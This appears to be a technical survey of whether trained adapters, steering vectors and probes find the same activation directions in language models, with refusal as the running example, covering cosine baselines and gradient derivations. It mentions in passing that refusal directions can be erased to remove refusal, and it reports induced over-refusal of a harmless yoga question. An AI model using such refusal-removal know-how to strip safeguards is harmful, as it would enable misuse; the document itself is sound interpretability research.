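# Do trained adapters find the same directions as contrastive steering vectors and probes?

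## The directions being compared and how agreement is measured

A large language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer to predict the next token. Much research on these models assumes that a concept or behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Under this assumption, moving a vector along the direction makes the behaviour more likely, and a vector's position along it indicates whether the concept is present.

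Researchers get such directions in two ways. They can train one by freezing the model, attaching a very small trainable part called an adapter, and adjusting it with gradient descent until the model behaves as they want. Or they can extract one by running the unchanged model on examples with and without the behaviour and computing a direction from its internal vectors. If both methods give the same direction, an extracted vector, which takes little compute, describes what fine-tuning did, and a trained adapter could also be used to detect the behaviour. If they give different directions, several unrelated directions control the same behaviour, and researchers learn little about the others by finding one.

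Refusal is a convenient example because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, the behaviour is easy to recognise, and every method below can produce a direction for it.

### The residual stream

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position carries one vector through all the layers. This vector is the residual stream. No layer replaces it; each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions within a layer as

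x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Because everything enters the residual stream by addition, an experimenter can also add a vector, which later layers will process like any other contribution. Steering does this by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Monitoring measures the size of h's projection onto v without changing the model.

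### Directions from training

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, fine-tune a model by freezing each weight matrix W and learning a correction BA made of two thin matrices. At rank one, B shrinks to a single column b and A to a single row aᵀ. Apart from a constant scale factor, the corrected matrix turns an input x into

(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (aᵀx) b.

The term aᵀx is a single number. Whatever the input, then, the adapter adds the same vector b, and only the amount changes.

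Training the adapter requires prompts with completions, because the objective is to make the tokens of the desired reply more probable. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) includes a refusal task built on ToxicChat, a dataset of benign and toxic prompts. The adapter's training set has ten pairs, in which toxic prompts go with the reply "I can't help with that" and benign ones with an ordinary answer.

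Steering with a fixed α pushes equally hard at every token. A rank-one adapter pushes along b with strength aᵀx, so a refusal adapter might push hard after a request for malware and barely at all after a request for a recipe. The steering method that Hsu and colleagues propose, CLAS, makes the kinship explicit. It keeps an extracted direction d fixed and trains only the strength:

h′ = h + (c · [h 1]) d.

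Here c is a learned vector, and the 1 appended to h allows for a constant term. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary steering.

Of the adapter's two vectors, only b plays the same role as a steering vector, because b is the one added to the stream. The vector a determines when b is added and how strongly. Often a and the steering vector have different numbers of entries, so their cosine is undefined. On the MLP's output matrix, for example, a has one entry for each unit of the MLP's inner layer, which is four times as wide as the stream in the classic design. Where the sizes do match, the cosine would compare a direction the adapter responds to with a direction that steering adds.

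Even b is a direction in the residual stream only if W writes to that stream, as the output matrices of attention and the MLP do. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights in their experiments, and the b of an adapter on the query matrix, for instance, is never added to the stream directly. Hsu and colleagues adapted the MLP's output matrix. The weight change b aᵀ also determines only the line along which the adapter writes, not the sign or length of b. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves b aᵀ unchanged, and so does doubling one while halving the other.

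Without a, only a trained constant vector remains. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which adds αv at one layer of a frozen model and adjusts v by gradient descent to make the desired responses more probable. Earlier work searched for a good value of α after training v, whereas Bao and colleagues train the two together. For refusal, the prompt-completion pairs used to train a LoRA adapter could also train this vector. A bias adapter stores such a vector in a bias term of the network. BitFit, one of the baselines in the LoRA experiments, trains only bias terms.

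Representation fine-tuning, the method of *ReFT* (2024), carries the low-rank idea over to activations. The residual stream has no weights of its own for LoRA to correct, so ReFT edits the stream directly. Its simpler variant, DiReFT, becomes at rank one

h′ = h + (wᵀh + k) v,

with w, the number k and the output direction v all trained on prompts with completions. This is the CLAS formula again; the difference is that DiReFT trains the direction and CLAS takes it from a probe. The main variant, LoReFT, uses one unit vector r to read the stream and to write to it, h′ = h + (wᵀh + k − rᵀh) r, which overwrites the stream's coordinate along r with a learned value. Hsu and colleagues use DiReFT, so "ReFT" in their results means the first formula.

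### Directions from extraction

A contrastive vector is any vector computed by comparing activations on two sets of examples. The standard kind is the mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. Subtracting the means gave one candidate vector for each layer and token position. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that was best at both inducing refusal when added and removing refusal when erased. Adding the chosen vector made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

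This calculation uses only labeled prompts, without completions. The labels show whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. The vector can still be called a refusal vector because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, and because adding the vector produces refusals.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. In logistic regression, the probability that an activation h belongs to the positive class is σ(wᵀh + b), where b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and it is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. Hsu and colleagues train their refusal probes on 180 ToxicChat prompts, each labelled toxic or benign, and note that one label per prompt costs much less than a written completion. Their main probe is a Recursive Feature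 Machine (RFM), which fits a nonlinear predictor, finds the directions in activation space along which its output changes most, and refits with more weight on those directions. Hsu and colleagues use the strongest direction as the steering vector.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Training on a large set of activations produces a dictionary of tens of thousands of directions, and each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where most of the coefficients fᵢ are zero. Each dᵢ is called a decoder vector, or sparse-autoencoder feature. Researchers then use labelled prompts to find the features that respond to refusal. Bao and colleagues warn that the dictionary might not contain the wanted concept at all. It may also split the concept across several features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes refusal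 as a shared core of features plus others specific to the kind of refusal, in which case one decoder vector captures only part of the behaviour.

### Cosine similarity and the chance level

The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which is appropriate because steering sets the strength separately. The squared cosine is easier to interpret because it is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. That share is about half for a cosine of 0.7 and one per cent for a cosine of 0.1.

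In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction is the first coordinate axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal means, so each averages 1/d. Since the cosine has mean zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution. For large d it is approximately normal, so the chance level for an absolute cosine is about √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or √(2/(πd)).

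| Width d | A model of this width | Chance level | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.018 | 0.066 |
| 3,584 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| 4,096 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| 8,192 | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.009 | 0.033 |

An average over layers varies less than the value from a single layer. Over the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, random directions would give a mean absolute cosine of 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.002 if the layers were independent. A measured average of 0.03 would then be clearly above chance, but the directions would still barely overlap.

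The formula also assumes that unrelated directions spread evenly through the space, but directions taken from a trained model may not. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of half of its ten speakers to build one set and recordings of the other half to build a second. The two "angry" directions matched at 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" matched at 0.60, far above the chance level even though they are different emotions. A direction for some other behaviour in the same model is therefore a much stricter control than a random vector.

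### Agreement between repeated runs

A cosine also needs an upper reference point, since no method returns the same vector twice. For a trained direction, the natural reference is its cosine with the direction from a second training run that differs only in its random seed. LoRA's standard setup starts b at zero and a at random values, so the seed affects b through the starting a and through random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) applied a similar idea to whole networks, using the distance between copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds as the baseline for judging other distances.

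*Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives a rough idea of how closely learned directions agree between training runs, though its directions don't come from rank-one adapters. It trained sets of directions five times on each of seven models and paired the closest matches between runs. The average absolute cosine was between 0.66 and 0.77 depending on the model, compared with 0.045 to 0.065 for random directions. The runs shared a starting point, so fully independent ones might agree less. Hsu and colleagues trained adapters with four seeds and report that average accuracy varied by less than two percentage points. This suggests that the adapters' behaviour is fairly stable across seeds, but their directions may still differ, because different directions might steer equally well.

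Recomputing an extracted vector from a fresh draw of examples is the equivalent of retraining with a new seed, and agreement tends to be higher. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors by averaging decoder vectors, redrew its contrastive examples and got cosines of 0.90 on a toxicity task and 0.97 on sycophancy. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), vectors from random halves of the data agreed at 0.91 or higher, except for some emotion and spatial vectors in image generation, which scored between 0.45 and 0.84.

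These self-agreement figures limit how well two methods can agree with each other. Suppose both methods find the same true direction, each with its own independent noise. If the cosine between repeated runs is s₁ for one method and s₂ for the other, the expected cosine between the two methods is √(s₁s₂). An adapter with a self-agreement of 0.70 and a mean difference with a self-agreement of 0.95 would then agree at about 0.82, even though they differ only by noise.

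### What has to match

Cosine similarity is meaningful only between vectors from the same model, or from the original model and a fine-tuned copy, because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system. Within one model, the two vectors should also come from the same layer, the same place within that layer, the same token positions and the same data, and they should use the same sign convention.

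There is some dispute over whether directions must come from the same layer to be compared. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) argues that directions from different layers are comparable because the residual stream is additive, so they share one space. In Gemma-3 12B, its vectors for three different prompt cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. This is good evidence that a high cosine across layers is meaningful. A low cosine is harder to interpret. In the same model, a vector from layer 3 did not align with any of the vectors for the same cue from other datasets. Either the layer or the data could be responsible, so a claim that directions disagree needs vectors from the same layer.

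Position within the layer matters because attention and the MLP add their outputs to the residual stream at different points. An adapter on the MLP's output matrix and a vector added after the layer act at the same point in models such as Llama, where the MLP's output is added last and isn't normalised first.

Token positions are harder to match. Hsu and colleagues take their probe directions from the last token of the prompt, while their adapters act on every token, including those of the reply. The original ReFT work edited only a few positions at the start and end of the prompt. A direction that separates prompts at their final token need not be the one that most affects the reply, so some disagreement could come from the difference in position alone.

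Extracted vectors have a natural sign because they point from examples without the property to examples with it, and Hsu and colleagues orient theirs so that projections correlate positively with the labels. An adapter's b gets its sign only from the average of aᵀx over the relevant tokens, so if that average is negative, the adapter pushes along −b. Comparisons involving adapters therefore often report absolute cosines, which are the same whether two directions match or are exactly opposed.

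The choice of data can raise or lower the cosine between two directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability or of a clear request. An adapter trained to refuse toxic prompts would therefore appear to disagree with a contrastive vector built from unanswerable questions, regardless of method. Smaller differences in data also matter. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), variants of one dataset gave more similar vectors when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on them. Shared material can raise the cosine, as in the speech model, where about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from using the same speakers' voices for both.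 Part of the cosine between two refusal vectors built from the same prompts could likewise come from topic or phrasing, so the safest comparison uses separate samples of the same kind of request.

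## What each method optimises, and when the directions should coincide

Two directions for the same behaviour can differ even when the layer, tokens and examples match, because each method solves a different problem. The mean difference depends only on the average activations of the two groups. A probe also depends on how widely the activations spread within each group. Gradient descent moves the vector in the direction that most raises the probability of the desired reply, and that direction depends on the layers after the one where the vector is added. In simple cases each method's direction has a formula, and comparing the formulas shows when the directions coincide.

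### Mean difference and probe

The mean difference, Δμ, is the direction along which the two groups' averages are furthest apart. Along a unit vector w, the gap between the averages is wᵀΔμ, which is largest when w points in the same direction as Δμ.

For a classifier, the spread matters too. If harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 units along some axis, but each group varies by 10 units along it, a prompt's position on that axis reveals little about its group. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical probe, therefore maximises

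(wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix describing how activations vary around their own group's average, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the probe's score within the groups. Substituting u = Σ^½ w turns the ratio into (uᵀΣ^−½Δμ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u is parallel to Σ^−½Δμ. In terms of w, this gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The inverse covariance shrinks directions in which the groups spread widely and enlarges those in which they spread little.

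Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that the ideal direction for logistic regression is also Σ⁻¹Δμ if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. Real probes, including those of Hsu and colleagues, often have fewer training examples than dimensions. The training classes are then usually separable, and a logistic probe with little regularisation tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. Σ⁻¹Δμ is only a rough guide to the direction of such a probe.

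The Fisher probe and the mean difference coincide exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, for example when the groups spread equally in every direction. Otherwise their cosine is positive, because ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ is positive, but it can be very small. If κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest, the lowest possible cosine is 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.57 for κ = 10 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000.

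Sadeghi and Becker connect the two directions with the family

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher probe, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. Some λ is necessary in practice, because a covariance estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. Letting λ shrink to zero in that case gives the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to all the within-class variation in the sample, which isn't the Fisher probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested detection and steering along the whole family, and found that the two work best at different points.

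The mean difference can also be recovered from the probe. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed, for brain imaging, that a linear model can put large weights on measurements unrelated to what it predicts. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simple example in which one measurement equals the target minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. The perfect predictor adds them with equal weights, although the second is useful only for cancelling the noise in the first. Haufe's correction multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data, which gives the second measurement a value near zero.

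For the Fisher probe, the correction returns Δμ. The covariance of all the activations together is Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples with the behaviour. Multiplying out,

Σ_h Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

The bracketed term is a positive number, so the result is parallel to Δμ. The two directions can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still contain the same information about the classes.

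*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), citing Kiho Park and colleagues, notes that the ordinary angle between a probe and a steering direction need not show how related they are. A steering vector is a displacement, whereas a probe converts an activation into a score. If we change coordinates with a matrix M, a displacement δ becomes Mδ, but a probe w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. This preserves the change in score, wᵀδ, but generally changes the cosine between the two vectors. With M = Σ^−½, which equalises the spread in every direction, Δμ and the Fisher probe both become Σ^−½Δμ, so their cosine is 1.

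### What gradient descent follows

A trained direction depends on r_t, the gradient of the desired reply's log-probability with respect to the residual stream at token t. Adding a small vector δ at that token changes the log-probability by about r_tᵀδ. The loss is the negative log-probability, so r_t is the negative of the loss gradient.

A constant vector v makes the same addition at every token, so its gradient combines all the r_t with equal weight. Starting from v = 0 with learning rate η, and averaging the loss over tokens, the first step is

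v₁ = η · mean(r_t).

A rank-one adapter adds (aᵀx_t) b, so the gradient for b weights each token by aᵀx_t:

b₁ = η · mean((aᵀx_t) r_t).

Because b starts at zero, the r_t are the same in both formulas if both additions enter the stream at the same point. The vector a stays fixed on the first step because changing it has no effect while b is zero.

The adapter's average splits into two parts:

mean((aᵀx_t) r_t) = mean(aᵀx_t) · mean(r_t) + Cov(aᵀx_t, r_t).

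The first part is parallel to the constant vector's step. The second part is zero if aᵀx_t is the same at every token or varies independently of r_t. Both methods then begin along the same line, as long as the average of aᵀx_t isn't zero. If the second part isn't zero, b also contains directions that help mainly on tokens where aᵀx_t is unusually high or low.

The random seed sets the starting a, which can affect the direction b first takes. The average in the formula equals Ra, where R = mean(r_t x_tᵀ) is the gradient for the whole weight matrix that ordinary fine-tuning would use, again with its sign reversed. If R is close to rank one, almost any starting a moves b along the same line, but if R has several strong directions, different seeds start b in different directions. On later steps, b moves along Ra and a moves along Rᵀb. While R changes little, repeating these updates pulls both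 vectors towards R's strongest pair of singular vectors, so runs with different seeds may converge if one pair clearly dominates.

These formulas assume plain gradient descent. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the steering vectors in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate by the size of its gradient. AdamW's first step keeps little more than the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. If those coordinates were normally distributed, the cosine between the gradient and its signs would be about 0.80, so the choice of optimiser alone can lower the agreement between directions.

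### When training and extraction should agree

Suppose refusal depends on a linear score, or readout, wᵀh that the later layers compute from the stream. Every r_t is then parallel to w. If this readout separates harmful from harmless prompts as well as the best linear classifier could, w is the Fisher probe, and training starts along Σ⁻¹Δμ. The mean difference Δμ points the same way only if it is an eigenvector of Σ.

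This condition is hard to meet because a language model's later layers needn't use the statistically best classifier, and r_t includes every way of making the desired words more likely. For example, a vector that directly promotes the word "can't" makes a refusal more likely even if it has nothing to do with recognising harm.

Limiting the size of the push could bring the trained vector closer to the mean difference. Suppose the vector must maximise rᵀv while vᵀΣ⁻¹v stays below a limit, which allows larger movements along directions in which activations naturally vary more. The solution is v ∝ Σr. If r is the Fisher probe Σ⁻¹Δμ, then v ∝ ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. The mean difference is therefore the best direction for moving the later layers' score without producing unusual activations, even when those layers read the stream along the probe direction. Ordinary cross-entropy training has no such limit,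 though a penalty for changing unrelated predictions might have a similar effect.

EleutherAI's post *diff in means* derives the mean difference Δμ from a different objective. It assumes that the experimenter doesn't know which readout the model uses, only that the readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Under the usual convex losses, βᵀΔμ is positive for any linear predictor βᵀx + α that meets this condition, so adding Δμ raises the predictor's score. Adding a vector that isn't parallel to Δμ lowers the score of at least one such predictor, so Δμ is the best choice in the worst case.

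If β is known, however, the most effective edit of a given length is along β. Gradient descent can use β because it measures the model's response directly. EleutherAI's argument explains why adding a mean difference tends to work, but it doesn't imply that training would find the same direction. It guarantees only that the score moves the right way, possibly by a very small amount.

### An example with three dimensions

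Take the values

Δμ = (2, 1, 0), Σ = diag(4, 0.25, 1), r = (1, 0, 3),

with r the same at every token. On the first axis the groups are 2 units apart and have a standard deviation of 2. On the second they are only 1 unit apart, but their standard deviation is 0.5. They don't differ at all on the third.

The Fisher probe divides each entry of Δμ by the variance on that axis, which gives (0.5, 4, 0). A constant vector trained from zero first moves along r. An adapter first moves along r or −r if the average of aᵀx_t isn't zero.

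| Direction | Vector | Share of squared length on axes 1, 2 and 3 | Rise in log-probability per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 1, 0) | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.89 |
| Fisher probe | (0.5, 4, 0) | 2%, 98%, 0% | 0.12 |
| First training step | (1, 0, 3) | 10%, 0%, 90% | 3.16 |

The cosine between the mean difference and the probe is 5/√81.25, or 0.55. The cosine with r is 0.28 for the mean difference and 0.04 for the probe.

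The probe lies almost entirely on the second axis because that axis best separates the classes relative to their spread. Moving activations along that axis doesn't change the reply, so the probe is a poor steering vector. Training mostly uses the third axis, which doesn't separate the classes but has the strongest effect on the reply. In a refusal experiment, such an axis might promote the opening words of a refusal but be equally inactive on harmful and harmless prompts at the token where researchers record activations. Contrastive examples drawn from other text, such as the replies, might reveal the third axis.

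All three vectors can produce the behaviour in this linear example, but matching the effect of one unit of the trained direction takes 3.5 units of the mean difference or about 25 units of the probe. In a real model, the linear approximation would probably become inaccurate before a vector was scaled up 25 times.

No direction in the family between the probe and the mean difference is close to r. With λ = 1.75, the average variance, the direction is about (0.35, 0.5, 0). Its cosine is 0.88 with the mean difference and 0.18 with r. Increasing λ further raises the cosine with r towards 0.28. Every direction in the family has a third entry of zero, which limits its cosine with r to at most 0.32.

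As expected, Haufe's correction recovers the direction of Δμ. With groups of equal size, multiplying the probe by the total covariance gives (4.5, 2.25, 0), which is 2.25 times Δμ. Rescaling the axes to equalise the spread turns both extracted directions into (1, 2, 0), but the readout becomes (2, 0, 3), whose cosine with that shared direction is only 0.25. The covariance therefore accounts for all of the disagreement between the two extracted directions here, while the gap to the readout comes from how the model uses its activations.

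Restricting unusual activations changes the trained direction from r to Σr = (4, 0, 3), which raises its cosine with the mean difference from 0.28 to 0.72. So how closely the trained direction matches the extracted one can depend heavily on what else the training objective penalises.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

When two vectors have a cosine near zero, it's tempting to conclude that they work through separate mechanisms. One linear readout is enough to show why this doesn't follow. Let r̂ be the readout's unit vector, and let u₁ and u₂ be two perpendicular unit vectors whose cosines with r̂ are c₁ and c₂. We can use u₁ and u₂ as two axes of a coordinate system, in which c₁ and c₂ are two of r̂'s coordinates. The squares of all its coordinates sum to 1, so

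c₁² + c₂² ≤ 1.

In three or more dimensions, any pair of values that satisfies this inequality is possible. Both cosines could be 0.7, and each vector would then have about 70 per cent of the best possible effect. In the example, the first and third axes are perpendicular and both make the reply more likely, though it takes three units along the first to match one along the third. With more dimensions, a hundred mutually perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 0.1 with r̂, and each would match the effect of r̂ at ten times the strength.

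Two vectors have to be similar only if both are very efficient. Their cosine with each other is at least

c₁c₂ − √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²)).

If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with r̂, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. If each has a cosine of only 0.5 with r̂, their cosine with each other could be as low as −0.5. Steering experiments usually choose the strength that works best for each vector, so two vectors can both succeed without being efficient.

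*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends the argument to all of a model's outputs. For a small change δ in the activations, Jδ gives the change in the logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. If Jv₀ = 0, the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the output. When v₀ is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is only 0.32.

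The argument requires such a v₀ to exist. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and usually far more rows than columns, so every direction could have at least a slight effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that J's effective rank is lower than its number of columns. Because J changes with the input, v₀ would also have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt to be harmless in general, so directions with a very small effect are more plausible than directions with none.

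The experiments add little support. For five traits in two models, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular unit vectors to a mean difference, and the average effect on classifier scores stayed below 0.2 standard deviations. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any particular readout, so a model with just one readout would give the same result. They also compared mean differences with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, they still classed the two vectors as equivalent, although their cosine was −0.54. Vectors that point partly in opposite directions should have clearly different effects on sentiment if they steer it strongly, so the steering may have been too weak for the classifier to detect.

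An extracted vector can include a direction v₀ that has no effect on the training replies. This happens whenever the groups differ along v₀, as the mean difference in the example includes the second axis. Training is less likely to add v₀, because r_tᵀv₀ is zero and the first step of gradient descent from v = 0 therefore has no component along it. AdamW can reduce this difference between the methods, because rescaling the coordinates may introduce a component along v₀.

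### Which adapters write a fixed direction

The trained methods can also find different directions from each other, depending on where they add their vectors. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer as Wh + c + αv, which treats αv as an addition to the existing bias c. But training a bias gives the same vector as training v only if the bias is added directly to the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues examine this with a lemma on gradients. Consider a block that computes

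h_out = h_in + f(Wh_in + c),

where f stands for whatever happens after the bias. For a vector added to h_out, the gradient is r, up to the fixed steering strength. For the bias, the chain rule gives J_fᵀr, where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. If f involves a nonlinearity or a normalisation, the two gradients generally point in different directions.

Wu and colleagues' formula wrongly includes a factor of Wᵀ, even though the bias is added after W. Their conclusion still holds for most biases inside a block. It fails for a bias on an output matrix whose result goes directly into the residual stream, because f is then the identity and the gradients are equal. This exception applies to the MLP's output matrix in Llama but not in Gemma 2, which normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.

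An adapter can change four matrices in attention. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws from the others, the value matrix determines what information it draws, and the output matrix writes the result to the stream. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compares rank-one adapters on these matrices in linear attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax. It proves that an adapter on the value or output matrix shifts the stream along one direction, whatever the data. With an adapter on the query or key matrix, the direction of the shift depends on the context.

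The reason is visible in the formula for one attention head. At token t, the head's output is

W_O · (A_t1 W_V h₁ + A_t2 W_V h₂ + …),

where A_ts is the weight that token t gives to token s. Adding b aᵀ to the output matrix W_O shifts the result along b. Adding it to the value matrix W_V shifts the result along W_O b, by an amount that depends on the input. In the second case, a comparison with steering vectors should therefore use W_O b. An adapter on the query or key matrix changes the weights A_ts instead, so the shift is a mixture of vectors taken from the surrounding text.

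With one head, the results for the value and output matrices also hold with softmax, because neither matrix affects the attention weights in its own layer. With several heads, an adapter on the whole value matrix can write a different direction through each head. Each head has its own attention weights, so the mixture of these directions may vary between inputs, and only an adapter on the output matrix is still guaranteed to write a fixed direction.

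In the paper's experiments, the shifts from value and output adapters were exactly rank one. Query and key adapters produced shifts less concentrated in a single direction, and these adapters needed larger weight changes to have a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed substantially, and their effect depended on the changes to the value and output matrices. Comparing one vector from such an adapter with a mean difference would miss part of what training did.

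Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, make a similar comparison for the MLP. In most current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h),

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They compare a small shift Δh in the MLP's input with small changes to its three weight matrices. To first order, the expressions have the same form, except that W_gΔh and W_uΔh take the place of (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, and the weight changes add a term (ΔW_d)m. A shift before the MLP has no counterpart to that last term, but a vector added after the MLP can supply it. For a rank-one adapter on W_d, the term is b(aᵀm), the same fixed direction with a varying amount.

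This first-order equivalence has several limits. One Δh generally can't reproduce changes in both W_g and W_u exactly, because it would have to satisfy two sets of equations, which in Llama-3.1-8B total 28,672 equations with 4,096 unknowns. The neglected terms also grow with the square of the change. Most importantly, Adila and colleagues allow the activation shift to depend on the input, so their result doesn't show that one constant vector can replace fine-tuning.

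Where an edit is applied can limit the shift it produces, even when that shift depends on the input. Adila and colleagues write a simplified block as x + W₂F(x), where x is the stream and F is the nonlinear part of the MLP. Changing W₂ affects only the second term, while a linear edit after the block multiplies both terms by the same matrix. So an adapter on W₂ and a ReFT-style edit of the stream can learn different functions from the same data, and their output directions may differ as a result.

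These limits may reduce accuracy only slightly. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent shifts after each block and, on their tasks, came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04 per cent of the parameters. But the shifts could come this close to fine-tuning's accuracy without using similar directions.

### When an adapter acts as a constant vector

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) approaches the equivalence from the opposite side, proving that under local linearity an added activation vector can be rewritten as a LoRA-style change to the weights that read it. For a single activation h, the identity is easy to check:

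W(h + v) = (W + (Wv)hᵀ/‖h‖²) h.

The extra matrix has rank one, with output direction Wv and reading vector a = h/‖h‖². For a different activation h′, it adds Wv multiplied by hᵀh′/‖h‖² rather than by 1. A fixed adapter reproduces a constant vector on every input x only if aᵀx is the same for all x.

This can nearly happen in real models, whose activations often contain a few coordinates that are almost constant and much larger than the rest. If coordinate k is close to C on every token, an adapter can set the kth entry of a to 1/C and the others to zero. Then aᵀx is close to 1 on every token, and the adapter adds almost exactly b.

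Training alone can move a towards such a coordinate. Once b is nonzero, the gradient for a is the average of (bᵀr_t)x_t. On coordinate k, where x_t is approximately C, this is approximately C times the average of bᵀr_t, which is large whenever adding b helps on average. If every training example shows the behaviour, a constant push is useful and there is little pressure for it to vary between prompts. The refusal data of Hsu and colleagues also contain benign prompts with ordinary answers, so adding b helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The contributions to coordinate k then partly cancel, and coordinates that distinguish the prompts matter more.

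Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert trained adapters into constant steering vectors. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, take the derivative of the activations with respect to s at s = 0, and average it over many inputs. For a single adapter on an output matrix that writes directly to the stream, the result at that point is

mean(aᵀx) · b.

The resulting vector is parallel to b, so their absolute cosine is 1 unless the average is zero. This cosine does not measure how well the vector replaces the adapter, because averaging discards the variation in aᵀx. If aᵀx has mean m and standard deviation s_a, the constant part accounts for m²/(m² + s_a²) of the adapter's average squared push. That share is 99.6 per cent when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.06, but half when the mean and standard deviation are equal.

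For adapters spread over several layers, Kunda and colleagues bound two errors. The error from treating the effect as linear in s is at most proportional to s² and to the second derivatives of the activations with respect to s. The error from using one average vector for all inputs has a mean square of at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. When Q is small, the adapter makes nearly the same change on every input. An adapter that refuses only harmful requests has to make different changes on different prompts, so a constant vector can match its direction and still make the model refuse too many benign requests.

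## How closely contrastive and probe directions agree with each other

Mean differences and probes come from the same activations, but their directions can differ, which limits how closely a trained direction can match both. If the cosine between them is c, no third direction can have a cosine above √((1 + c)/2) with both. At c = 0.25, that limit is 0.79. Measured values of c range from about 0.25 to almost 1, depending on the model, the concept and how researchers fit the probe.

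### Measured cosines

The closest agreement comes from a very easy classification task. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) recorded Qwen3-0.6B's activations at the last prompt token for 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar token length. In each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi computed the mean difference and trained a logistic-regression probe. The average cosine between them was 0.85, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance at the model's width of 1,024. The cosine was 0.99 in the first layer, fell to a minimum of roughly 0.75 near layer 15, and rose to 0.85–0.89 in the later layers.

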